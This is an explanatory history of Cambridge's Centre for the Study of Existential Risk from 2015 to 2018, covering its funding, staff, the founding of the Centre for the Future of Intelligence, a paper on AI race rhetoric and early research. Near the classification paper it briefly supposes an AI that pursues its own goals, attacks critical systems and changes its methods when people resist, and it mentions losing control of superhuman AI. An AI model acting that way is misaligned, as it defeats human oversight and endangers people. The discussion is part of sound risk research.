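# The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2015 to 2018

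## What was CSER, and how did it get its first research staff?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Three people founded it in 2012: Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded the internet phone service Skype. It had no research team until September 2015. A year later it had about eight researchers, and most of its money came from one grant that would end in 2018.

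An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as through a collapse from which survivors could never recover. A global catastrophic risk threatens serious harm on a planetary scale, but recovery may still be possible. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. CSER worked on both kinds of risk. In its grant projects, it also used its own term, extreme technological risk, for catastrophic threats from powerful new technologies. According to the description of its main grant, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, these threats deserved particular attention because few scientists had looked seriously at the most extreme effects that artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology might have, whereas people had known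 about asteroids and nuclear war for decades.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) come up often in CSER's early history. FHI, a research institute at the University of Oxford directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lent CSER its first manager. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, later funded FHI's work on biosecurity and AI governance, so FHI's research partly overlapped with CSER's. FLI is a US non-profit that funds and promotes work on risks from AI and other technologies.

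### Three years without a team

The idea for the centre goes back to a taxi ride that Price and Tallinn shared in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, described the conversation as the start of his route into the subject. Rees, who had been warning since the turn of the century that one species could now determine the planet's future, became the third founder.

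The founders went public in November 2012, when they had no premises, no staff and no long-term money. CSER's announcement, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, presented the three men as proposing a centre. The Associated Press (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, reported that the university planned to launch it the following year. The three-year gap was therefore due partly to the early announcement and otherwise to funding.

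Tallinn gave CSER its first funding, a seed donation that paid for lectures, workshops, public outreach and the staff time needed to write grant applications. It also bought out a fraction of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's time at FHI so that he could manage CSER from 2013; he later became its executive director. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities housed the new centre and provided logistical support. This kept a small operation going while it looked for research funding. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits Tallinn's "generous donation" with setting up the centre, but the amount is not public.

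The founders hoped that a European grant would pay for the research. In January 2013 CSER and FHI applied to the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of academic research, for a sizeable five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta were to lead it. The bid passed the first two rounds of assessment, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to be hiring a full team in the spring of 2014 if it passed the last. CSER reported that the assessors had ranked the bid highly but had not selected it.

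CSER announced that news and two new donors in the same notice. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of Golden Seeds, an investment fund for start-ups in New York. Their gifts, also of unpublished size, were to pay for another year of workshops, lectures, media work, network-building and fundraising, but again not for research salaries. In the meantime, CSER kept up a public presence, including a joint lecture by the founders in Cambridge that February, *Existential Risk* (2014), and kept applying for grants. It also failed to win at least one smaller grant, for a postdoctoral researcher to study the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles.

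The European decision therefore delayed CSER by about a year. CSER might have put out its call for researchers in spring 2014, but did so in spring 2015, after other grant applications had succeeded.

### The 2015 job adverts

The spring advert was for up to four full-time postdoctoral researchers, with a closing date of 24 April. Three projects were ready to start. Dasgupta would supervise work on the ethics of extreme technological risk, especially where standard cost-benefit analysis fails. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist, would supervise work on horizon scanning, a structured way of asking experts to spot emerging threats and opportunities early. Rees and Robert Doubleday, of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, would supervise work on responsible innovation, meaning how to encourage caution among developers of risky technologies without discouraging innovation. Applicants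 could instead propose their own project in up to 1,500 words. The main test was how well the person and the project suited CSER's broad aims.

This openness drew an objection from a reader who was thinking of applying. The advert asked for a doctorate in a relevant field, but the academics it named were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography, and the reader could not see what those fields had in common. It was also unclear which journals the research would appear in, how much of it would be science and how much economics or politics, and what sort of job a researcher might hold two years later. A postdoc normally works under a senior person in the same field, and the reader worried that a new interdisciplinary centre might have no such person, so that a young researcher could end up just helping with other people's projects. A long proposal did not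 seem worth writing if the people reading it might only wonder why it had been sent to them.

Price replied that the three shared a wish to apply their expertise to managing extreme risks from new technologies. CSER did not want to list every possible field, because it expected some applicants to have ideas that nobody at the centre had thought of. He expected the researchers to publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines, which would spread awareness of the subject there, and most of them to go on to careers in those disciplines.

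Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply was longer and conceded more. He thought fields including computer science, epidemiology, climate modelling, risk assessment and policy were plainly relevant, and said CSER was surely missing others. He had no general answer on supervision, which CSER would arrange case by case, often by pairing an adviser inside the centre with a specialist elsewhere. In the failed project on sulphate particles, the researcher would have spent part of the time with a climate group in Germany. If CSER could not find proper support for someone, he thought that might be a good reason not to go ahead. He also offered to read a half-page outline from anyone unsure whether a full application was worth the effort.

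The objector was right about the wording of the advert, and someone helping CSER at the time agreed that later ones should be more specific. The next advert, CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015), dated 5 October, gave each research post its own questions and list of relevant disciplines, though it still welcomed people from other fields. The three research posts covered how to evaluate extreme technological risk, whether the culture of science is badly suited to managing it, and responsible innovation. The fourth post was for an academic project manager. Posts on evaluation and responsible innovation had also been advertised in the spring, which suggests that the first round had not filled them.

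Between the two adverts, CSER acquired staff and money. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. A $2,744,668 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as project director. The grant averaged about $915,000 a year, or roughly £600,000 to £700,000 at the exchange rates of the period. CSER's annual budget was around £750,000 in 2017, so the grant probably paid for most of the centre.

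CSER's other early funding is less well documented. Its public lectures carried the Blavatnik name by 2016, so the Blavatnik Family Foundation was presumably giving by then. A few years later, CSER thanked the Hauser-Raspe Foundation and the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment among its funders, but did not say when they gave. The amounts these three gave are not public. The Isaac Newton Trust, which distributes money from Trinity College within the university, seems to have started funding CSER later, since its *Annual Report* for 2014–15 has no entry for CSER. The Future of Life Institute's $1,000,000 grant came later still. According to the institute, its support allowed CSER to fund a director's post for five years from July 2023.

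### Eight researchers and a shortage of administrators

Ó hÉigeartaigh took stock in the summer of 2016, in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016). Between September 2015 and August 2016, he wrote, the centre had gone from one researcher to eight. The newcomers and their fields were:

- Shahar Avin, who was classifying scenarios for global catastrophe
- Yang Liu, decision theory for advanced AI
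- Bonnie Wintle, horizon scanning
- Catherine Rhodes, biological risk and the governance of biotechnology, along with academic project management
- Julius Weitzdörfer, law and governance of catastrophic risk
- Simon Beard, the ethics of population size and what might replace cost-benefit analysis
- Adrian Currie, how well scientific culture copes with extreme risks

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh himself bring the total to nine, so the count of eight presumably leaves out one of the two directors. Tatsuya Amano, who worked on catastrophic environmental risk, was to arrive in September. CSER was also about to interview for an administrator and another researcher on biological risk.

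The team covered ethics, law, decision theory and the study of science well, but nobody on the list specialised in machine learning or laboratory biology, even though the centre's founders had talked mostly about AI and biotechnology. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the centre had won its first grants partly because of its leaders and their reputations, and that those grants had a heavy philosophy and social science component. He expected later grants to bring in more people from the sciences and technology. Until then, CSER relied on partnerships with other Cambridge groups, such as the Machine Learning Group and the synthetic biology initiative, for much of its technical knowledge.

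The grant terms also left CSER short of operations staff, which probably hurt more from day to day. Most of the grants did not allow it to hire people for project management, communications, fundraising or administration, so it could win money for eight researchers and still have hardly anyone to organise their workshops. CSER had advertised for an academic project manager in October 2015. The following summer, Rhodes was combining that work with her research, and the centre was about to advertise again. Ó hÉigeartaigh said CSER's operations were heavily constrained compared with those of similar organisations. He also apologised to supporters for communicating so little over the year, which he put down to the workload. Because of the staff shortage, he made operations a fundraising priority and valued unrestricted gifts, which could also pay for a workshop at short notice or a promising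 doctoral student.

CSER's growth was nearly over because it had committed all its current grant money, and AI posts would mostly come through its new sister institution, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was due to open that October. Without new grants, CSER's overall funding would end in September 2018. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main goal for the next two years was to find money to last beyond that date.

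### How CSER got past 2018

The largest published sum in the rescue came from inside Cambridge. In March 2018, the trustees of the Isaac Newton Trust (2018) awarded £668,145 over five years towards salaries at CSER. The Trust's ordinary project grants stopped at £60,000, but in November 2017 it had opened the first call for a new class of strategic grants worth up to £1 million each, according to its *Annual Report* for 2017–18. The trustees shortlisted seven of the nine applications, and all seven received at least part of what they requested. In her welcome to the same report, the Trust's director mentioned funding "to secure the future of a major research Centre", almost certainly CSER.

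The award averaged about £134,000 a year, less than a fifth of what CSER had been spending in 2017, and covered only part of the cost of three research associates. The Trust usually required recipients to find matching money elsewhere, which CSER could use in its appeals to donors. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced that philanthropists and foundations had matched the grant, and that together with new grants and renewals this would support the research from 2019 to 2024. They thanked the Blavatnik, Hauser-Raspe and Grantham foundations, FLI's fund, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Ahren Innovation Capital and a donor named Luke Ding, among others. They did not give amounts or say which gifts matched the grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given a total of over $200,000 by June 2022, according to *Centre for the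 Study of Existential Risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation also funded a successor project, A Science of Global Risk, and described the first grant as the pilot for it.

CSER kept hiring after the September 2018 deadline. In a report to its management board late that year, CSER (2018) announced that Luke Kemp would join the horizon-scanning strand of Managing Extreme Technological Risk, a project whose original grant period had already ended. Lauren Holt would support a new project on chronic disease threats with money from Schmidt Sciences. CSER had also recruited an administrator and an academic programme manager, the kind of staff it had lacked in 2016. Of the early researchers, Currie had left in September for a lectureship in philosophy at Exeter, and Amano was about to take up a research fellowship at the University of Queensland.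 Two departures are limited evidence, but Currie's is the kind of move back into a home discipline that Price had predicted when the first advert went out.

With the renewal, Rhodes, who had joined CSER as a researcher on biological risk, became its executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh stayed as co-director and took charge of an AI programme that CSER shared with the Leverhulme centre. The new funding was still temporary and was due to end in 2024. A donor, Carl Feinberg, later provided more lasting support by endowing a professorship of global risk at CSER. The University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* puts his gift at several million dollars.

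## Why did a separate Centre for the Future of Intelligence come out of CSER?

On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had awarded it £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which would study the opportunities and dangers of AI. This was the largest grant that CSER's staff won between 2015 and 2018. CSER had developed the proposal with its host, the humanities research centre CRASSH, but CFI was a separate organisation from the start. The most likely reason is that the Trust was offering money only for something new. The founders also wanted to study aspects of AI beyond its possible catastrophes, and to offer researchers longer careers than three-year grants allowed.

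### The Leverhulme competition

The Trust had opened its competition a year earlier, in December 2014. According to its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), it offered up to £10 million over ten years for each centre and asked for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that could transform the understanding of a topic important to society. It expected each centre to combine several disciplines, perhaps in a new mix, and was willing to fund somewhat riskier research than usual.

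Each UK university could lead only one bid, so proposals first competed within each university. In Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a research manager described one such contest, in which academics put forward ten proposals and a panel from across the faculties struggled to choose between subjects that had little in common. The manager thought the Trust wanted a "realistic" centre with no equivalent anywhere in the world. Cambridge also had to choose a single bid, so the AI proposal must have beaten any others its departments wanted to submit.

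CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, so Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues probably developed most of the proposal without a research team. Price gave CRASSH much of the credit, saying in the University of Cambridge's announcement (2015) that a proposal joining four universities and many disciplines would have been impossible without its expertise.

### Four universities and seven projects

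CFI was based in Cambridge, with Price as director and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, as deputy director. Nick Bostrom led a partner group at Oxford, Murray Shanahan led one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell led one at the University of California, Berkeley. Ghahramani, Shanahan and Russell were all AI researchers, so CFI began with technical expertise that CSER's own team lacked.

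The grant averaged £1 million a year, more than CSER's 2017 budget, but the four universities shared it, and the amount each received is not public. Bostrom expected it to help FHI "significantly further scale up" its own research, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015).

Most of the research began well over a year after the award. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the centre would first find an executive director, to start in October 2016, and then fill about ten postdoctoral posts across the four universities and elsewhere, most of them from April 2017. The philosopher Stephen Cave became executive director. By the summer of 2016 CSER expected five of the posts to be in Cambridge, covering technical AI safety, AI policy and responsible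 innovation, philosophy, and "roadmapping", or charting the steps by which AI might develop.

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with a speech by Stephen Hawking, who said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing to happen to humanity. The centre planned seven projects for its first three years. The University of Cambridge's launch notice, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, named four of them: science, values and how intelligence might develop; policy for responsible innovation; whether governments could regulate autonomous weapons; and trust and transparency. Adrian Weller led the project on trust and transparency, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016).

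### Why it was not a programme within CSER

The founders explained why CFI should have a wider remit than CSER's work on AI, but in their announcements they gave no direct reason for making it a separate organisation.

CSER chose its subjects by how bad the outcome could be, whatever the cause, while CFI studied AI, whether the outcome was good or bad, near or distant. A nuclear war caused by human error would therefore interest only CSER, a court's use of an AI system that nobody could explain only CFI, and the loss of control over a superhuman AI both. Ó hÉigeartaigh gave lethal autonomous weapons as an example of the nearer problems that CFI would add. He also said that long-term safe and beneficial development of AI would be "at its core", so the new centre kept CSER's original concern.

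Ó hÉigeartaigh described the new centre's remit a little differently to different audiences. In the version the Future of Life Institute published, he called it "broader" than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers cared about catastrophic risk above all, Ó hÉigeartaigh's *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* (2015) called it "slightly broader".

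His other stated reason was that CFI would help make AI's long-term effects a subject in which talented people could expect to build a career. He thought this was one of the most important things it would do. CSER's three-year main grant offered little security.

Neither reason required a new organisation, because CSER could have widened its AI programme and a ten-year grant would have given its staff the same security. The terms of the competition explain the separation better, although this is an inference. CSER and FHI already studied catastrophic risks from AI, so a bid to enlarge CSER would have looked weak if the Trust wanted a centre without an equivalent. A centre on all the consequences of AI could more easily be presented as new. The competition may also have shaped the remit, since it was easier to argue that a topic was important to "contemporary societies" if it included weapons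 and automated decisions as well as machines that might not exist for decades.

Reputation may also have mattered, though none of the founders gave it as a reason. In 2016 CSER was still trying to make existential risk a more reputable subject, and some AI researchers were perhaps happier to join a centre whose name did not mention extinction.

Because CFI was separate, CSER could not use the Leverhulme money to close its own funding gap after 2018 or to pay for its work on biology and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh described CFI as a "major side project" that CSER had spun off, and CFI had won more money than CSER had.

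### How the centres shared work on AI

Cambridge already had a share in another AI centre before the Leverhulme award. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave FHI and CSER about £1 million ($1.5 million) for a joint Strategic AI Research Centre. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy supplied the money, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Bostrom was the centre's director, and CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) described him and Ó hÉigeartaigh as leading it together. It was meant to develop policies that governments and industry leaders could adopt, according to the project summary reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016). Its remit was much narrower than CFI's, because it would focus on the long-term effects of AI, especially once systems exceeded human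 abilities in most areas that matter.

In principle, then, CSER covered catastrophes of every kind, CFI covered AI of every kind, and the Strategic AI Research Centre covered policy for very advanced AI. In practice the work overlapped. CSER's plans in 2016 included:

- decision theory for AI, by Yang Liu and Price
- a working group on milestones in AI
- technical safety research with Weller, the Machine Learning Group and CFI
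- strategy and policy with both CFI and the Strategic AI Research Centre
- the governance of autonomous weapons with Cambridge's Lauterpacht Centre for International Law, although CFI had its own project on the subject

The arrangement depended on a few people who each held several jobs. Price directed CFI as well as CSER's main grant project. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER, helped lead the Strategic AI Research Centre and later took charge of an AI programme that CSER and CFI shared. Bostrom led FHI, the Strategic AI Research Centre and CFI's Oxford group. This overlap probably made cooperation easy, but it also makes it hard to credit a piece of AI research to one centre. Adding up each centre's list of achievements would count some work twice.

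### The paper on an AI race

As part of this cooperation, the executive directors of the two centres wrote a five-page paper together. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the growing habit of describing AI development as a race between companies or countries. It shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. The Partnership on AI, a body that includes the leading AI companies, sponsored the award, according to CSER's *Best Paper Award* (2018).

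Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that talk of an AI race partly reflected real events. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They then distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one.

In an actual race, developers have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict may become more likely. An earlier model, *Racing to the precipice*, shows how the first danger arises. Several teams are trying to build the first AI, which they all expect to be extremely powerful, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Suppose that two laboratories would both prefer to spend six months on testing. If one expects the other to skip the tests, it has a reason to skip them too, because it may lose the race if it doesn't. At the model's Nash equilibrium, where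 no team can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the teams may accept a considerable risk of disaster. More teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger.

Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is really racing. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which took up the argument, warned that people who think in terms of winning and losing come to treat ethical considerations as obstacles, and that research groups become less willing to cooperate. Such talk could also help to start a race, because a government that believes its rival is racing may begin to race too, and the rival will then see its own fears confirmed. The earlier model suggests that this rhetoric could also affect safety by making teams more hostile, since hostility is one of the things that determine how much risk they take.

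Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted AI researchers to help respond to these dangers, and they sketched other ways of describing AI development that might encourage collaboration. But better communication is not enough without some way to agree on precautions. In *Racing to the precipice*, more information also increased the risk, so rivals who only learn more about each other's progress may become less careful.

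The obvious objection is that the race is real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* raised the same concern about rhetoric but added that a race had "long since established itself" in practice. If so, new language will not change anyone's incentives, and a country that stops racing because it dislikes the metaphor may lose. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has argued that the greatest risk of AI is that China uses it to win global dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstructed the reasoning behind such views before rejecting it. On this reasoning, sufficiently powerful AI would let whoever controls it take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily, so it matters greatly who builds it first, and talk of a race is a necessary warning.

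Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied that racing is in nobody's interests, not even the likely winner's, because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) described three dangers for the United States: China might win, the race might cause a war, or people might lose control of the AI. A race makes war more likely partly because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may think they would win. Rendall and colleagues also judged that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could provoke one, but outsiders cannot easily check China's intentions.

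The objection shows that better language would not be enough. It does not refute the paper's main claim, because a real competition can become more dangerous when the people in it believe that only victory matters.

Race talk has since become much more common, at least in Washington. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as the best humans. Ó hÉigeartaigh has continued to work on the subject, and co-authored research on how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is based on that research. In June 2026 another Cambridge group, the Bennett School of Public Policy, published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays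 against the arms race framing. Its contributors warned that the framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had identified a lasting problem early, but their paper had no visible effect on how American politicians talked about AI.

### CFI after ten years

If the Leverhulme grant's ten years began when CFI opened, they ended around October 2026. By then CFI had a more permanent place in the university. In November 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which brought together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. CFI and CSER each kept their own name and leaders.

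The Institute also teaches courses, including master's degrees in AI ethics and in global risk, according to Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Institute for Technology and Humanity, University of Cambridge*, a directory entry last updated in July 2026. Student fees may provide steadier income than research grants, although the Institute has to spend some of the fees on teaching.

In 2026 Rachel Adams was CFI's executive director and Sonja Amadae was CSER's director, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff*. Cave had become CFI's academic director and a co-director of the Institute. Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher in 2016, was still on the academic staff. So at least a few people had found the lasting careers that Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped for.

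The Institute for Technology and Humanity now describes CFI's subject as the "nature, ethics and impact" of AI, and reserves human extinction and the collapse of civilisation for CSER. A one-line description is weak evidence of what researchers work on, but it fits the broader of the two remits that Ó hÉigeartaigh gave in 2015. He also said that year that CFI would try to add longer-lasting funding to the Leverhulme money. The Institute's website still lists CFI under the Leverhulme name and mentions no replacement grant.

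## What did the researchers study, and what did the 2016 conference add?

CSER's main project, Managing Extreme Technological Risk, rested on the idea that one team could use the same methods to study dangers as different as an engineered virus and an uncontrollable AI. Its stated hypothesis was that researchers who worked on these risks together, with strong links to technologists and policymakers, would produce new insights and approaches. Price said in the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that CSER wanted to write a manual, "metaphorically speaking", for managing such risks.

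According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the researchers would start with a preliminary model of what managing these risks requires, put some of it into practice, and revise it based on their successes and failures. The foundation expected papers, best practices and a larger research community, but it set no test of whether shared methods worked better than separate ones.

### Cost-benefit analysis, horizon scanning and responsible innovation

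Dasgupta supervised the work on ethics, which dealt with dual-use technologies, those that can be used for both good and harm. CSER's advert for the post, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, gave nuclear power, bioengineering, geoengineering and AI as examples. Any sensible policy has to weigh their benefits against their risks, and the usual way is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

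This fails when the probabilities are tiny and unknown. If a new technique has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths, which a large medical benefit might outweigh. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million deaths and the technique looks indefensible. Nobody has the data to tell these two probabilities apart for something that has never happened.

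Another difficulty is how much weight to give future generations. Economists often discount future benefits, and at 3% a year, one life today would count as much as about 2.6 million lives in 500 years. Without discounting, people not yet born could outweigh everyone now alive, and a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction might seem better than almost any other use of money. Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek later proposed an approach based on a social contract, which generally means looking for rules people could agree to live under instead of adding up gains and losses. Their proposal is a chapter in Rhodes's edited book *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (2024).

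The horizon-scanning researchers also had little past data, so they asked experts. Wintle helped write a practical guide to one method, called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert looks into a question and makes a private estimate. The experts then compare and discuss their answers and estimate again, and the organisers combine the final figures. Because everyone commits to a view before the discussion, a senior or forceful person is less likely to sway the group.

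In November 2017 Wintle and others published a scan of 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, only some of which were risks. They presented it at that year's meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, where, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, participants said that such exercises helped an underfunded treaty body keep up with the science. By spring 2018 the horizon-scanning team also had an online register of extreme technological risks, according to CSER's *We're hiring!* (2018). Such forecasts are hard to judge because, if a predicted danger never arrives, the experts may have been wrong, or someone may have acted on the warning.

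In its work on responsible innovation, CSER wanted to learn from how societies had governed new technologies in the past and to compare forms of regulation. Jo Husbands of the US National Academies, who spoke at CSER's first conference, wanted scientists to treat the possible misuse of their research as an ordinary professional responsibility, much as they already treat plagiarism. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018), contrasted this with relying on explicit legal rules. Scientists may follow a norm more readily if they regard it as their own, but it will not stop somebody who intends to do harm.

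### Classifying catastrophes by how they unfold

The best example of the common approach is a paper by six CSER researchers and advisers. Avin, Wintle and colleagues, in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), sorted catastrophes by three questions instead of by cause:

- Which critical system fails?
- How does the harm spread around the world?
- Why do people fail to prevent or limit it?

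They defined a system as critical if disturbing it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from basic physical conditions, through human cells and organs, to ecosystems and the supply of food and health care. How a failure spreads is a separate question because a local failure, such as a bad harvest in one region, falls far short of a global catastrophe.

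A volcanic super-eruption that throws out 1,000 cubic kilometres of ash and rock, for example, would devastate the surrounding region, but most people live too far away for the blast to kill them. The critical system for them is food, because material in the atmosphere would block sunlight and crops could fail for several years. The harm would spread through the air without human involvement.

The third question is why the failed harvests would lead to mass starvation. Nobody can reliably stop an eruption, although another paper from the same period, by David Denkenberger and Robert Blair, assessed ambitious and untested ways of trying. People might also have failed to prepare another source of food. Avin and colleagues looked for such failures among individuals, within institutions and between countries. In this case, voters and officials might ignore a danger that seemed remote, there might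 be no ministry responsible for feeding people without sunlight, and governments might refuse to share their food.

An asteroid impact or a nuclear war could also darken the sky and ruin harvests. Food that can be produced without sunlight would therefore help after all three disasters, while deflecting asteroids would help with only one. Someone who studied each danger separately could easily undervalue such food. Avin and colleagues did not conclude that governments should prioritise it, since that also depends on how likely the disasters are, how well the food would work and what it would cost.

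They suggested two other uses. A government facing a new danger could look up which kinds of expert it needed, and researchers could search for combinations of system and spread that nobody had studied.

Avin and colleagues published a table of eight scenarios that covered only the failing systems and the means of spread, not the reasons prevention failed. Including those reasons would have split each scenario into many, since a pandemic that starts because of poor veterinary surveillance calls for different policies from one that starts with a laboratory accident. Leaving them out was a serious gap, because they are often the part a government can act on. The eight scenarios were also chosen partly because they were familiar, so the table mostly rearranged known dangers.

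The table included AI only as a weapon, although the founders had also worried about losing control of it. An AI that pursued its own goals might attack several systems and change its methods when people resisted. This would probably be hard to show in a table that gives each danger a fixed set of routes.

### Three days at Clare College

CSER held its first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk at Clare College from 12 to 14 December 2016. CRASSH (2016) announced that the conference would bring together what Tallinn called the "xrisk ecosystem", the growing community of people inside and outside universities who worried about the hazards of powerful technologies. They were to discuss where to direct their efforts over the rest of the decade and beyond. The Templeton grant and a supplementary grant from the Future of Life Institute paid for the conference.

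The conference gave one day each to AI, environmental damage and bioengineering, in that order. On each subject, the organisers wanted to cover the current understanding of the risks, past attempts to deal with them, and what to do next. CSER's list of speakers included the AI researcher Toby Walsh, the climate physicist Tim Palmer, the conservation scientist Peter Kareiva, and Claire Craig, the Royal Society's director of science policy. Younger researchers could submit papers for sessions on the second day.

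*What can x-risk learn from established fields?* (Barnes, 2017) gives the fullest account of the lessons. It consists of one attendee's notes, which Barnes warned might contain mishearings and misunderstandings.

Rowan Douglas, of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, described how mathematical models had changed reinsurance, the business of insuring insurance companies. Before the 1990s, many people in the industry thought catastrophes were impossible to model well. Afterwards, prices followed the models closely. When modellers revised their estimate of how fast hurricanes lose energy over the American coast, prices soon shifted. Prices did not shift after the very costly disasters of 2011, because the losses were within the range the models had predicted.

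Barnes concluded that insurance might give developers of risky technologies an incentive to be careful. This seems plausible for accidents that an insurer could pay for. Insurance would work much less well for existential risks, because modellers have no records of human extinction to work from, as they do for hurricanes, and no insurer would survive to pay the claim.

Victoria Krakovna, of the Future of Life Institute, explained how AI safety had become respectable. About five years earlier, according to Barnes, talking about it could get a person labelled a crackpot, but by 2016 leading AI researchers openly supported it. Krakovna credited three things:

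- a conference in Puerto Rico that brought the main people together in relaxed surroundings
- a rule against attributing remarks to speakers, which let them voice views they could not express publicly
- a research agenda that connected safety to technical problems in mainstream AI

She recommended continuing to talk to individual researchers, publishing at ordinary machine learning conferences and letting different organisations try different tactics. Her own institute had organised the Puerto Rico meeting, so she was partly explaining its success. AI's rapid progress in those years had probably also made the subject harder to dismiss.

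Several of the talks were about communication. In one example, researchers who spent $250 million studying why salmon were declining in the Snake River, in the north-western United States, found that removing dams would not be enough to save the fish, but publicity and later spending still concentrated on the dams. Another speaker cited a study in which people cooperated less when they were unsure where a dangerous threshold lay than when they were unsure how bad crossing it would be. Barnes inferred that campaigners should offer clear thresholds, even completely artificial ones. This would be poor advice for a research centre, which would lose credibility once people discovered that it had made the thresholds up.

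### Slow collapses and the distraction objection

Currie edited a special issue of the journal *Futures*, published in 2018, that included many of the conference papers. It had fifteen papers, according to *CSER Special Issue*, including the introduction by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh. CSER researchers wrote two of the other fourteen, the classification paper and one by Currie on geoengineering, so the issue mostly published work by people outside the centre.

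One of its main arguments was that researchers had focused too much on sudden events such as asteroid strikes and the arrival of a superintelligent AI. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas wrote about "boring apocalypses", in which civilisation declines through slower, connected failures. Kareiva and Valerie Carranza thought the greatest environmental danger was people's ignorance of how stresses on ecosystems amplify each other. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh cited fossil research suggesting that even an asteroid strike causes a mass extinction only when living communities have already lost some of their resilience.

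If this is right, researchers need to study the condition of a society as well as the size of the shock. A country with full granaries and a working government might survive a drought that could ruin one already weakened by war and debt. But this makes the field very hard to define, because almost any social problem could weaken a society a little. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that strict limits might be difficult to set. They wanted to keep specific work on sudden disasters and also examine other developments from the perspective of existential risk.

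The issue also contained an objection to CSER's interest in advanced AI. Christine Aicardi and colleagues, writing about ethics in the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, called the growing speculation about general AI "somewhat premature". They thought it drew attention away from more pressing social and ethical problems caused by specialised systems that were already spreading quickly.

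Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that too much attention to some risks can hide others, but replied that the choice "needn't be a zero-sum game" because a healthy field could study both near-term and distant threats. They added that work on current technology could also help later, by involving the right experts and a wider range of people and by making developers more accountable.

Their reply works better for the whole field than for a single centre. A researcher CSER hired to study superintelligence could not spend the same hours on unfair automated decisions. CFI eased this conflict in Cambridge because it had its own money to study the nearer-term problems.

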